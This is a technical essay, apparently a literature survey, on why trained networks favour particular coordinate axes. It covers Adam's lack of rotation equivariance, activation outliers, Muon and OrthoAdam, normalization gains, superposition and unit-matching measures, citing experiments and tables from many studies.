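Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, give a short proof that gradient descent is rotation-equivariant. Let f be the loss as a function of the weights w, and describe the same loss in rotated axes by f_R(w) = f(Rᵀw). By the chain rule, the gradient of f_R at Rw is R∇f(w). With learning rate η, one step from Rw therefore gives

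Rw − ηR∇f(w) = R(w − η∇f(w)),

which is the ordinary step, rotated. Since this holds at every step, the whole path rotates too. Momentum makes no difference, because it only adds up past gradients.

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m of its gradient and v of the gradient's square, and moves the weight by η·m/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant. On the first step, after Adam's standard correction for starting both averages at zero, m is the gradient and √v is its absolute value. Every weight therefore moves by about η, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient.

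Suppose the gradient is (1, 0.1). Ignoring the minus sign that makes the step go downhill, gradient descent moves along (1, 0.1), but Adam moves along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees with the matrix Q from the earlier ReLU example, the gradient becomes (0.64, 0.78). Both numbers are positive, so Adam moves along (1, 1) in the new axes. Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), which points along (1, 0). Adam's direction therefore differs by 45 degrees depending on which axes it uses, even with the same weights and the same loss, while gradient descent moves along (1, 0.1) in both cases.

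Adam does not respect rotations because it squares and divides coordinate by coordinate. Singh (2026) notes in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that Adam still respects changes that only reorder coordinates or flip their signs, which are the same symmetries that a layer of tanh units has. Singh also proves that an update rule that applies one fixed function to every entry of the gradient respects rotations only if the function is linear. The optimizers RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also work coordinate by coordinate and do not respect rotations either.

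Muon, a newer optimizer for weight matrices, adapts its steps without using the native axes. It writes the gradient (or its running average) as G = UΣVᵀ, the singular value decomposition. The columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors, and Σ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, which measure how strong the gradient is in each of the corresponding directions. Muon replaces G with UVᵀ, which makes all the nonzero singular values equal to 1. If we rotate the axes on the input side, G becomes

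GQ = UΣVᵀQ = UΣ(QᵀV)ᵀ.

This is a singular value decomposition with the same U and Σ, so Muon's update is U(QᵀV)ᵀ = UVᵀQ, which is the original update rotated by Q. The same reasoning applies to the output side. For a matrix with a single row, Muon rescales the gradient to length 1, so (1, 0.1) becomes (0.995, 0.0995) whichever axes we use.

Like Adam, Muon strengthens the weak parts of a gradient, but it defines those parts by the gradient's singular directions, which rotate with the gradient.

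Singh tested these predictions on a small transformer that learned addition modulo 47. For each test, Singh took two identical copies of the network and rotated the queries and keys within each attention head of one copy, which leaves its function unchanged. Singh then trained both copies on the same data in the same order. With SGD, the copies stayed the same apart from rounding error. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and the difference was about 10,000 times as large as between two copies that differed by a perturbation of 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. With Muon, the copies diverged later, but no more than slightly perturbed copies did, which suggests that numerical instability was the cause.

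### Changing the optimizer

If Adam causes the outliers, replacing it with SGD should remove them. In a 12-million-parameter transformer trained to write children's stories, the excess kurtosis of the residual stream rises above 100 with Adam but stays at about 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needs about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul and colleagues made a similar comparison with a GPT-2 model of 130 million parameters. All the versions in this table used a single normalization gain and a modified softmax. The modified softmax lets an attention head attend to nothing, because the head's attention weights don't have to add up to 1 as they do with the ordinary softmax. The table gives kurtosis, not excess kurtosis.

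| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

The SGD runs were eight times as long as the others. SGD with momentum produced the best model in the table, so its low kurtosis isn't a sign that it learned less.

But SGD also differs from Adam in not adapting its step sizes, which might affect outliers for reasons unrelated to axes. Singh shows how much this can matter in a simpler problem, recovering a hidden matrix from incomplete measurements. Adam's error was 0.570, while a version that shared one adaptive step size across all the weights had an error of 0.201. A third version, which kept a separate step size for each row of a matrix but still respected rotations, had an error of 0.461. Singh concludes that the dependence on axes accounts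 for only about 30% of the gap between Adam and the shared version.

Kaul and colleagues' OrthoAdam is a better control. It multiplies the gradient of each parameter array by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. This keeps the step sizes adaptive without tying them to the native axes. The kurtosis fell from 140 to 3.0, and perplexity rose by only 0.2. In longer runs with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and the modified softmax together reduced the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 and slightly improved perplexity. These kurtosis values exclude the first token, where the kurtosis had been even higher.

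He and colleagues obtained a similar result with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in axes it derives from recent gradients. Switching from Adam to SOAP cut the kurtosis of a 125-million-parameter model from 61.4 to 5.1, where the minimum on their measure is 1. Perplexity improved from 15.40 to 14.80, so the adaptive steps that make Adam fast don't have to create outliers.

Increasing ε makes Adam itself less adaptive. When ε is much larger than √v, Adam divides every gradient by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent with momentum. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ lowered the kurtosis from 61.4 to 43.6 in the small model. In a model with 7 billion parameters it kept peak kurtosis below 10, compared with more than 600 at the default setting, but training slowed considerably. Smaller learning rates also reduced outliers, sometimes without slowing training.

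These experiments show that Adam's dependence on axes can cause outliers, but they don't fully explain how. In the example above, Adam turned a gradient of (1, 0.1) into a step along (1, 1), which makes the two coordinates more equal and so seems unlikely to produce a few enormous ones. He and colleagues split the change in kurtosis at each step into terms with different powers of the learning rate, and found that the higher powers drive most of the growth. This fits the effect of smaller learning rates, which shrink those terms the most, but it doesn't predict which coordinates will grow.

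Their work does help with a question the trace identity left open, which is whether activation vectors that become more alike also develop large coordinates. They found that this link depends on whether the optimizer works coordinate by coordinate.

### How normalization contributes

The experiments of Kaul and colleagues also give evidence against blaming Adam alone. OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when the normalization layers had a single gain. This table shows the kurtosis for each combination, with the modified softmax throughout:

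| Normalization | Adam | OrthoAdam |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm | 245 | 188 |
| RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 230 | 381 |
| RMSNorm, single gain | 140 | 3.0 |

OrthoAdam did worse than Adam when each coordinate had its own gain. Removing either the separate gains or Adam's use of the native axes alone left many outliers, and only removing both eliminated them.

This may seem odd, since one can fold separate gains into the next weight matrix after training. During training, though, the gains and the matrix are separate parameters, and this affects how fast each coordinate learns. Suppose coordinate j has gain γⱼ, and the next layer applies the weights Wᵢⱼ. Only the product Mᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼγⱼ affects the output. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to M, one small step of gradient descent on W and γ changes M by approximately

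−η(γⱼ²Gᵢⱼ + Wᵢⱼ Σₖ WₖⱼGₖⱼ).

Without separate gains, the change would be −ηGᵢⱼ. In the first term, each gain acts like a learning rate for its own coordinate. If γⱼ is 2, that term is four times as large as when γⱼ is 1. The second term adds up the gradients for coordinate j alone, so it depends on the native axes even at the start of training, when every gain is 1. Separate gains therefore break the symmetry even under plain gradient descent. It is less clear whether they would produce outliers under SGD, because Kaul and colleagues ran SGD only with a single gain.

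*Same Function, Different Trajectory* (Kim, 2026) studies this effect for pairs of matrices in which rescaling one can offset rescaling the other. Doubling a query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but gradient descent then moves the doubled matrix four times less relative to its size, and the halved one four times more. Kim proves that no standard optimizer, including gradient descent, keeps the original and rescaled models equivalent if they share a learning rate. The symmetry argument is therefore limited to rotations. Gradient descent keeps rotated copies of a model equivalent, but not all copies that compute the same function.

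Normalization contributes to outliers even without learned gains. He and colleagues compared several kinds of normalization in models trained with Adam and found the highest kurtosis in a model whose normalization layers had no learned parameters. They then designed a transformer block without standard normalization of the residual stream, using other techniques to keep training stable. A 7-billion-parameter model built from these blocks matched the ordinary model's loss, and its peak kurtosis stayed below 10 even though it was also trained with Adam.

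Normalization without gains treats all rotations alike, so it can't be the source of the preference for the native axes and must instead amplify one that Adam creates. This would make sense if large coordinates are useful for rescaling the others, which they can do only when the network divides by the vector's length. He et al. likewise attribute extreme outliers to an interaction between normalization and optimizers that adapt each coordinate separately.

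One of Kaul and colleagues' results is harder to explain this way. When they put the ordinary softmax back, a model with OrthoAdam and a single gain had a kurtosis of 323. In a longer run, the high kurtosis was mostly at the first token, where it was 446, compared with 20 at other positions. The softmax acts on attention scores, which don't depend on the axes of the residual stream, so it could amplify an existing preference for the native axes but not create one. Something else in those runs must have created the preference, and the experiments don't identify it.

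### The embeddings

A transformer's embedding matrix stores one vector for each token in the vocabulary and writes it to the residual stream before the first layer. Engineers who train with Muon usually train this matrix with Adam instead. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that this exception is enough to preserve most of the activation outliers.

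They trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each, varying the optimizer and testing two changes to the architecture. One was normalization with a single gain. The other was an embedding projection, which adds a learned square matrix after the embeddings and another before the final matrix that produces the token scores.

| Version | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
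| Adam | 1,819 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575 | 11.4 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361 | 11.7 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus one architectural change | 67 or 703, depending on the change | 11.2 or 12.3 |
| Muon with Adam for the embeddings, plus both changes | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Replacing Adam with Muon everywhere except in the embeddings barely reduced the kurtosis. Using Muon for the embeddings too reduced it greatly, though not to zero, and slightly worsened perplexity.

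Models with only one of the two changes still had heavy tails, so each remaining cause can produce outliers without the other. Adam still updates the embeddings in the stream's native axes when the model has a single gain but no projection, and separate gains still distinguish those axes when the model has a projection. Only the two changes together removed the heavy tails. Park and colleagues suggest that once outliers start to form at one point in the network, they spread through the rest of it.

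The projection doesn't add to what the model can compute, because engineers can multiply it into the embedding matrix after training. It starts as an orthogonal matrix and separates the axes in which Adam updates the embeddings from the axes of the stream. Similarly, the shared rotation in the 2023 experiments moved the outliers out of the stored stream and into the axes of the layers' weights. A kurtosis of 0.04 in the stream therefore doesn't rule out heavy tails in the axes of the embedding matrix.

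Park and colleagues then trained a model with both changes on a trillion tokens, and its kurtosis stayed near zero throughout. Muon and the two changes added 2% to the training time. When they reduced the model's weights and activations to 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an equivalent model trained with Adam.

### Is Adam responsible?

Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary contributor to outliers. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a method for making models easier to quantize, describes large outliers as "preventable artifacts of AdamW's basis preference and anisotropic update dynamics". (AdamW is the usual version of Adam, with a different form of weight decay.)

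There is good evidence that Adam alone is responsible for outliers, if this means that Adam can create them without another component that distinguishes the axes. When normalization used a single gain for all coordinates, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 140 under Adam. The high kurtosis disappeared when they rotated the axes in which Adam computed its updates.

The evidence is against the idea that outliers would disappear if engineers stopped using Adam in its native axes. OrthoAdam still left a kurtosis of 188 or more in models with separate gains. Normalization also affects how large the outliers become when Adam does start them, as the 7-billion-parameter model without normalization shows.

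According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon for pretraining, and the usual practice is to keep AdamW for the embeddings, output projections and scalar parameters. This setup resembles the one that had an excess kurtosis of 1,575 in Park and colleagues' experiments. These larger models may well have a different kurtosis, but their developers' use of Muon isn't enough to conclude that their native axes are like random ones.

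### Training can need axes that the computation does not

Training may make certain axes statistically distinct, but whether it would work as well in other axes is a separate question. If it wouldn't, training depends on a basis. This is a third claim, distinct from both statistical preference and functional necessity. The finished network might work just as well after a rotation, even if an optimizer would have struggled to find it in the rotated axes.

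Maes and colleagues tested this by rotating the gradients before giving them to Adam and rotating the resulting step back, so that only the optimizer worked in different axes and the network computed as usual. With random rotations that mixed all the network's weights, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters trained 16% more slowly, and an image transformer trained 96% more slowly. ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, was barely affected.

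They think the slowdown occurs because a random rotation averages many gradients together, which makes their typical sizes more alike. Adam then gives all the weights similar step sizes and loses much of its ability to adapt. But the native axes aren't the best ones. When Maes and colleagues rotated each weight matrix into the singular directions of its gradient, GPT-2 trained faster than without rotation.

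These rotations act on the weights, and most of them don't correspond to any rotation of the activations. A global rotation can mix a weight in the first layer with one in the last, which a change of axes in the residual stream can't do. The slowdown therefore doesn't show that training needs the stream's native axes.

Experiments with narrower rotations come closer to answering that question. An optimizer that rotates only the weights leading into the same unit mixes that unit's input coordinates, just as a rotation of the stream does for matrices that read from it. Maes and colleagues found that these rotations did no harm and slightly improved GPT-2. Training slowed when the optimizer instead mixed the weights leading out of the same unit, as a rotation of the stream does for matrices that write to it. But the 2023 model with independent rotations, whose layers shared no axes in the stream,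 trained about as well as the baseline.

OrthoAdam's results also seem to conflict with the slowdown, because it rotates the gradients of each parameter array but barely raises perplexity. Part of the explanation may be that Kaul and colleagues compared models after a fixed number of steps. Late in training, the loss falls so slowly that even a sizeable delay has little effect on the final perplexity.

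The choice of axes can also affect what a network learns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) describes a small ReLU network trained to separate one cluster of points in the plane from two others, where the best boundary is bent. Adam learned a bent boundary, while gradient descent learned a straight one. Rotating the data by less than six degrees made Adam learn a straight boundary too, and it was worse than gradient descent's. Running Adam in axes computed from the average behaviour of the gradients restored its advantage, because those axes rotate with the data.

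This example is artificial, and the analysis uses a simplified form of Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. Still, the example shows that Adam's advantage can depend on how the data line up with the axes.

Training can also depend on a function's parameterization, even without a rotation. Kim took a partly trained transformer with 123.8 million parameters and rescaled pairs of matrices in a way that preserved its predictions. The rescaling barely changed the loss, but after further training the perplexity was 3.78 higher than in a model without the rescaling. Restoring the balance between the matrices removed almost all of the difference.

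### Fine-tuning with a different optimizer

If an optimizer leaves its mark on a network, switching to another one might cause problems. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, trained two language models with 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each on Wikipedia articles with both optimizers. This table gives the final perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning:

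| | Fine-tuned with Muon | Fine-tuned with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained with Muon | 0.716 | 0.739 |
| Pretrained with Adam | 0.719 | 0.710 |

Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimizer that had originally trained it. For LLaMA-2 7B, which its developers trained with Adam, the difference was larger on mathematics, where the model scored 61.7% after fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. The gap mostly disappeared when Qu and colleagues froze the original weights and trained only a small correction to them.

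They explain the mismatch by saying that Adam tends towards solutions in which the largest single weight is small, while Muon tends towards solutions with a small spectral norm (the most a matrix can stretch any vector). On this account, switching optimizers for fine-tuning disrupts the structure that pretraining built. They don't attribute the mismatch to coordinate axes or outlier dimensions.

However, the two norms treat axes differently, because rotation can change the largest weight but not the spectral norm. A result that Qu and colleagues prove about linear regression illustrates this. For a single input x = (1, 0.1) with a target output of 1, their simplified version of Adam ends at the weights (0.91, 0.91) and Muon ends at (0.99, 0.099), both of which give the correct output. If we rotate the input by 45 degrees, train again and rotate the weights back, Muon's solution is unchanged,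 but Adam's becomes (1, 0).

So axes could be part of the explanation, but the fine-tuning experiments don't test this. One test would be to copy a model trained with Adam, rotate the copy's residual stream, adjust its weights to compensate, and fine-tune it with Adam. The rotated copy would compute the same function as the original but no longer have outliers on its axes. If it fine-tuned noticeably worse than the original, the mismatch would be at least partly due to the axes.

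Singh did something similar on a smaller scale, rotating only the queries and keys in GPT-2 Small's attention heads. After fine-tuning the original and the rotated copy, Singh could average their weights without increasing the loss. This suggests that the query and key axes matter little in fine-tuning, but Singh did not rotate the residual stream, where the outlier dimensions are.

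## Layers that need a basis but do not always line up with it

In the residual stream, training favours axes that the computation doesn't need. A hidden layer with an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU or GELU does need its axes, as the algebra of these functions proves, but that doesn't determine which features training will put on them or whether each feature will get its own axis.

### Rotating a layer and retraining the rest

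The algebra shows only that no matrix after an activation function can undo a rotation before it. Several later layers, retrained together, might still compensate for the rotation or learn a different function that is just as accurate. Brown and colleagues tested this on a small convolutional network that classified CIFAR-10 images (tiny photographs in ten classes) with 92% accuracy. They multiplied the first layer's values by a random orthogonal matrix just before the activation function, froze the rotated layer, and retrained all the later layers on the same images. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on through the network.

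Retraining did not recover the lost accuracy. The error grew as the rotations reached deeper layers, and it was about as high as in a comparison network whose early layers kept their random starting weights. Rotating and freezing just one layer also reduced accuracy significantly, again more in deeper layers, so the loss did not come only from errors accumulating across layers.

The comparison with random weights is the most informative. Before the activation function, a rotated layer contains exactly the same information as the original, yet later layers could make little more use of it than of untrained features. Much of the benefit of training the rotated layer therefore came from how its features lined up with the axes of the activation function. The evidence is weaker for the first few layers, because the network also performed fairly well when they were random.

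### Equal accuracy with different units

Brown and colleagues found that networks that start from different random weights do not end up with the same units in a different order, even though a random basis works so badly. They paired the units of two networks to maximise total covariance and measured how well the pairs matched. For ResNet-20, another image classifier, the match stayed far from perfect and barely changed as they made the network up to 32 times wider. In all but the narrowest versions, two trained networks matched less well than two untrained ones.

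Earlier work seemed to show that wide networks do share their units. If we reorder one network's units to match another's and then average their weights, the averaged network loses less accuracy the wider the two networks are. But Brown and colleagues conclude that this happens because wide networks are more robust to noise, not because their units match more closely. They saw a similar improvement with width when they skipped the reordering, and even when they averaged a trained network with a random one.

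A small example shows how a network can need its axes when another network does equally well with different units. Suppose there are four possible inputs, and the correct output is 1 if the two numbers have the same sign and 0 otherwise. Two networks with two ReLU units each solve this task:

A: ½[ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ − x₂)]

B: 1 − ½[ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)]

| Input | Correct output | Hidden units of A | Hidden units of B |
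|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 0) |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

Each network needs its axes. If we apply the 45-degree rotation Q from the earlier ReLU example just before A's ReLUs, the inputs (−1, −1) and (1, −1) both give the hidden vector (0, 0). They have different correct outputs, so retraining later layers can't get both right. The same rotation makes B fail in the same way. But the task doesn't favour A over B, and no unit in A responds to the same input as any unit in B.

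Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove in *Contravariance Theory* that this freedom disappears under certain conditions. The units of two ReLU networks must match if the networks agree up to a linear map and a constant both before and after the layer, and the task uses all of the layer's units. A and B agree after the layer but not before it, because A's units receive x₁ + x₂ and B's receive x₁ − x₂.

In larger networks, the early layers seem to influence which features end up on which later units. Brown and colleagues kept the first two blocks of a trained network and retrained the rest from new random weights. The later units of the resulting network matched the original's much better than those of a fully independent network did. This held for both a convolutional network and a vision transformer.

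### More features than units

In the four-input task, each hidden unit responds to exactly one input. Most layers can't give each feature its own unit because they have more features to represent than units. The incentive to align features with units then competes with the benefit of letting features share units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al.) calls this sharing superposition.

The balance shifts in one of Elhage and colleagues' small models, which has ten input features, five hidden ReLU units and an output layer trained to reconstruct all ten features. Each feature counts for three quarters as much in the loss as the one before it. They varied how often the features were active, trained 1,000 models at each setting, and examined the one with the lowest loss.

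| How often each feature is active | Features represented | Units with only one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs or more | 5 | 5 |
| 20–50% | 6 | 3 |
| 15% | 7 | 2 |
| 12% | 7 | 1 |
| 5–8% | 8 | 0 |
| 4% or less | 10 | 0 |

In the last row, each feature activates its own pair of units. Five units form exactly ten pairs, so every feature gets one.

A simplified version of this code shows why sharing units works well only when features are rare. Suppose every active feature has the value 1 and adds 1 to each of its two units. To read a feature, the output layer adds up its two units, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If only one feature is active, its output is (1 + 1) − 1 = 1. Every other feature shares at most one unit with the active feature, so its output is 0 and the reconstruction is perfect. Errors occur only when two or more features are active together.

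The alternative is to give five features a unit each and ignore the other five, which causes an error whenever an ignored feature is active. If each feature is active on 4% of inputs, the pair code makes an error on about 6% of inputs and the dedicated units on about 18%. If each feature is active on half the inputs, the error rates are 99% and 97%, but the dedicated units always get their five features right.

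Elhage and colleagues selected the best of 1,000 models each time, so bad training alone is unlikely to explain why the features failed to align. Sharing units gave a lower loss. Adding an L1 penalty on the hidden activations removed superposition from their toy models but raised the loss.

The paper acknowledges a weakness in this model. Reconstructing the input doesn't require a ReLU in the hidden layer, so the model learns not to use it where possible. When the hidden units had biases, training made the biases positive, and the units stayed in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged. Such a layer no longer needs its axes on the training data, as with the always-positive units discussed earlier.

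"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes models trained to compute the absolute value of each feature. This task needs the ReLU, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). With three features and six units, the model learned this formula exactly, using one unit for the positive side of each feature and another for the negative side. With 100 features and 40 units, each unit represented a single feature when features were active on at least 30% of inputs. At 10%, a few units represented additional features, and at 0.1%, every unit represented many. So features can fail to line up with single units even in a layer that depends on its nonlinearity.

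The native basis can be statistically favoured even when features share units. In the pair code, each feature's direction has two nonzero entries out of five, whereas after a random rotation it would almost certainly have five. An interpretability researcher who looks at one unit at a time will find a confusing mixture of features, but the units are still better axes than random ones.

### Changing the activation function

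The features in these toy models are known in advance. In other networks, researchers have to look for structure in the activations, which is complicated by the fact that a nonlinearity also shapes its output. A ReLU never outputs negative values, and a random rotation destroys this pattern, so even an untrained layer favours its native axes after the ReLU. Activations just before the nonlinearity are better for finding out what training adds.

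George Bird did this in two studies from 2025. The main experiments in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* used autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Bird examined a hidden layer with no activation function before it. He trained the networks from Gaussian starting weights using gradient descent with momentum, without normalization or weight penalties. These choices treat all rotations alike, so by the symmetry argument in the previous section, only the activation function could make the hidden layer favour particular axes.

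The network whose tanh acted along rotated axes, described earlier, was one of these autoencoders. Its activations clustered around the rotated axes only after training. The clusters appeared wherever Bird put the function's axes, which is good evidence that a required basis can cause a favoured one.

But this clustering doesn't mean that each unit had its own feature, because most images must have produced activations near the same axis. For some pairs of axes, about 90% of the activation vectors fell inside the beam at its peak, while for many other pairs almost none did. Beams of this width around perpendicular axes don't overlap, so a peak of 90% leaves at most 10% of the vectors for all the other axes.

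Activations can also cluster between the special directions instead of along them. Bird tried activation functions with evenly spaced special directions, one more than the layer had units. In small networks the activations gathered midway between these directions, and in larger networks they gathered along the directions. The reason for this difference is unclear.

The second study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, removes the special directions. It compares ordinary tanh with a version that keeps a vector's direction and changes its length from r to tanh(r). Both functions turn (2, 0) into (0.96, 0), but ordinary tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76), while the modified version turns it into (0.63, 0.63). The modified version treats all directions alike, so the adjacent weights can absorb any rotation and the layer doesn't need a basis.

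Bird trained five autoencoders with ordinary tanh and five with the symmetric version on CIFAR images, keeping everything else the same. With ordinary tanh, the activations gathered into narrow beams, some along the axes and some midway between two of them, while their distribution stayed mostly smooth with the symmetric version. Bird also counted the activation vectors that lay close to a plane through two axes, so one image could count several times. This count rose from roughly 2,000 early in training to 200,000 late in training with ordinary tanh, but stayed at roughly 2,000 with the symmetric version.

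Leaky ReLU and a symmetric version of it gave similar results, which suggests that the function's symmetry matters more than its exact shape. In a deeper network, some clusters formed with the symmetric tanh, but most did not lie along the native axes. Those clusters probably reflect the images.

These experiments help answer whether trained networks ever have a required basis that their activations ignore. Untrained ReLU networks do, but all of Bird's trained networks showed some clustering along or between the required axes, although for a few he had to widen the beam to detect it. His trained networks were all small autoencoders, so larger networks or those trained on other tasks may still ignore a required basis.

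### Training networks to match or avoid a reference

Bird also reports preliminary evidence that autoencoders with more clustering reconstruct images less accurately. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion about special axes. They hypothesise that certain axes help a network perform its task because the activation function breaks rotational symmetry.

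Researchers trained 180 networks to classify CIFAR-10 images, 100 with the AlexNet architecture and 80 with MyrtleCNN. Each network's loss also included a term that either rewarded or penalized alignment between one of its layers and the same layer of a reference network. They measured alignment with a score from *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), which compares individual units and doesn't require the two layers to be the same size. At every layer they tested, the networks rewarded for alignment classified images more accurately than those penalized for it (p < 10⁻⁴). The gap was wider in deeper layers. The reported statistics imply that each comparison involved 20 networks, presumably ten rewarded for alignment and ten penalized for it.

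The extra term in the loss could itself explain this gap. A network trained to match a trained reference can copy useful features the reference has already learned, which is probably quicker than discovering them from scratch, especially in only 20 epochs (passes through the data). A network trained to avoid the reference has a second goal that may conflict with classification. Without a group trained on classification alone, we can't tell how much of the gap arises because matching helps and how much because avoidance hurts.

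Even with that group, it would be hard to attribute the gap to axes. Srivastava and colleagues note that their score reflects similarity between whole populations of units as well as between single units. A network can lower the score by representing the same features along different axes, or by not representing those features at all. Omitting the features would reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to axes. It could also explain why the gap widens with depth, because the deeper layers of a classifier contain more of the class information that the task needs.

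The results of Brown and colleagues add to this doubt. Networks trained from different seeds already have poorly matching units and still perform well, so high accuracy can't depend on the axes of one particular reference. The experiment may support only the weaker claim that moving a network unusually far from the reference lowers accuracy.

A better control would be to rotate the reference's activations before using them as the target. Rotation would preserve the information and the distances between images but change the axes. If networks that matched the original did better than those that matched the rotated copy, the axes would be a likely reason. Repeating the comparison with one of Bird's symmetric activation functions would test the rest of the hypothesis, since the advantage should disappear when the function has no special axes.

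### When each unit carries one factor

Experiments like these can show that alignment happens without showing when to expect it. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove that under certain conditions the best solution gives each unit exactly one of the underlying factors that generated the data. In their setting, an unknown invertible function turns a list of hidden factors into an input, such as an image, and a network learns to classify the input. They first prove that if the network has enough units, the part of its representation that affects the classification is a linear function of the factors. This still allows every unit to be a mixture of all of them. To rule out mixtures, they add several assumptions:

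- There are exactly as many units as factors.
- Neither the activations nor the factors are ever negative.
- Within each class, the factors are independent and follow exponential distributions, so most values are small and a few are large. This is the sense in which they are sparse.
- Among the solutions that classify equally well and have the same total variance within classes, training picks the one with the smallest average squared activation.

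(They also assume that the classes are equally common and equally variable, as measured by entropy.)

An example with two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, shows the role of these assumptions. Each factor has an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit that carries only z₁ has an average square of 1² + 1 = 2. A unit that carries 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ also has variance 1, but its mean is 1.4, so its average square is 1.4² + 1 = 2.96. In general, a unit that carries az₁ + bz₂ with variance 1 has an average square of 2 + 2ab. If a and b can't be negative, this is smallest when one of them is zero, so a limit on the size of the activations favours units that don't mix factors.

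The argument would fail if activations could be negative, because the limit on activation size would then not distinguish the native basis from a rotated one. The rotation that produces the first mixture also produces a second unit that carries −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂, with an average square of only 1.04. The average squares of the two mixed units add up to 4, the same total as for two dedicated units.

Zhou and Klindt checked the theorem on artificial data with five factors, 100 classes and an encoder that ended in five ReLU units. They scored alignment by pairing each unit with one factor and averaging the correlations. They used weight decay as a proxy for the limit on activation size. Without it, only 3 of 10 runs reached a score of 0.90 within a million training steps. With the strongest weight decay they tried, all 10 did, and the typical time to reach that score fell from 640,000 steps to 133,500.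 In the runs that failed to align, the encoder still captured the factors almost perfectly up to a linear map, but the factors did not line up with individual units.

They then relaxed the assumptions one at a time, starting from a score of 0.994. Making the factors moderately dependent on each other lowered the score only to 0.968. Giving them random signs lowered it much more, to 0.770 when each sign flipped with a probability of 10% and to 0.049 at 50%. This fits the calculation above, because factors with an average of zero can be mixed without raising the average square.

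Sparsity helps alignment here but moved features off the axes in the toy models because the two settings differ in how many units they have relative to features. The toy models had fewer units than features, and sparsity let features share units with little interference. Zhou and Klindt's theorem assumes a unit for every factor, so the network gains nothing by sharing. They also prove that with too few units, the best representation is generally not even a linear function of the factors. Nobody knows how many factors a language model would need to represent, but if there are more factors than units in a layer, the theorem gives no reason to expect one factor per unit.

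The conditions are sufficient for alignment but may not be necessary. In one test, Zhou and Klindt removed the final ReLU, so that the five units fed straight into a linear classifier, and the alignment score was still 0.968. The classifier could have absorbed any rotation of those units, so the network favoured a basis it didn't need. Weight decay can't have picked out the native axes, but Adam, which they used for training, could have. Repeating the test with SGD and Gaussian starting weights would show whether the alignment came from the optimizer.

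## What it shows when separately trained networks share axes

Zhou and Klindt could measure alignment because they had generated their data from known factors. Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind photographs or text, but researchers can use a second network as the reference instead. Two networks trained separately from different random weights cannot influence each other's axes. If many units in one respond to the same inputs as single units in the other, the match may suggest that the shared axes are not accidental, but it does not prove that the task requires them.

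If rotating one network's axes reliably lowers how well they match those of a separately trained network, something in the training setup must distinguish the native axes. This follows from the earlier symmetry argument. If every part of the setup treated all rotations alike, the two networks' axes would lie at a random angle to each other, and a further rotation would not change the match on average. The lower match doesn't show that the finished network's computation needs those axes.

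### Rotating one network step by step

Most measures of similarity between networks ignore axes by design and compare only distances and angles. The usual reason, given in *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025), is that two networks can encode the same geometry in different axes, so requiring unit-to-unit matches would exaggerate the difference between them.

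Meenakshi Khosla and Alex Williams designed *Soft Matching Distance* to detect what those measures ignore. They show two networks the same images and correlate every unit in one with every unit in the other. If the networks have the same number of units, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. If the numbers differ, a unit can split its share of the matching among several partners, but every unit in both networks must use exactly its share.

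This rule prevents a large network from looking similar to everything. In one example, two networks of three units each have nothing in common, and a third network consists of copies of all six units. If each unit in the small networks were simply paired with its closest match in the large network, both small networks would match it perfectly. Soft matching gives each small network a score of 0.5 against the large one, because half of the large network's units have no counterpart in the small one.

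To test whether the axes matter, Khosla and Williams multiply one network's activations by Q^α, where Q is a random rotation and α runs from 0 to 1. A rotation in many dimensions turns several perpendicular planes, each by its own angle, and α scales all the angles. If Q turns a plane by 80 degrees, Q^0.5 turns it by 40.

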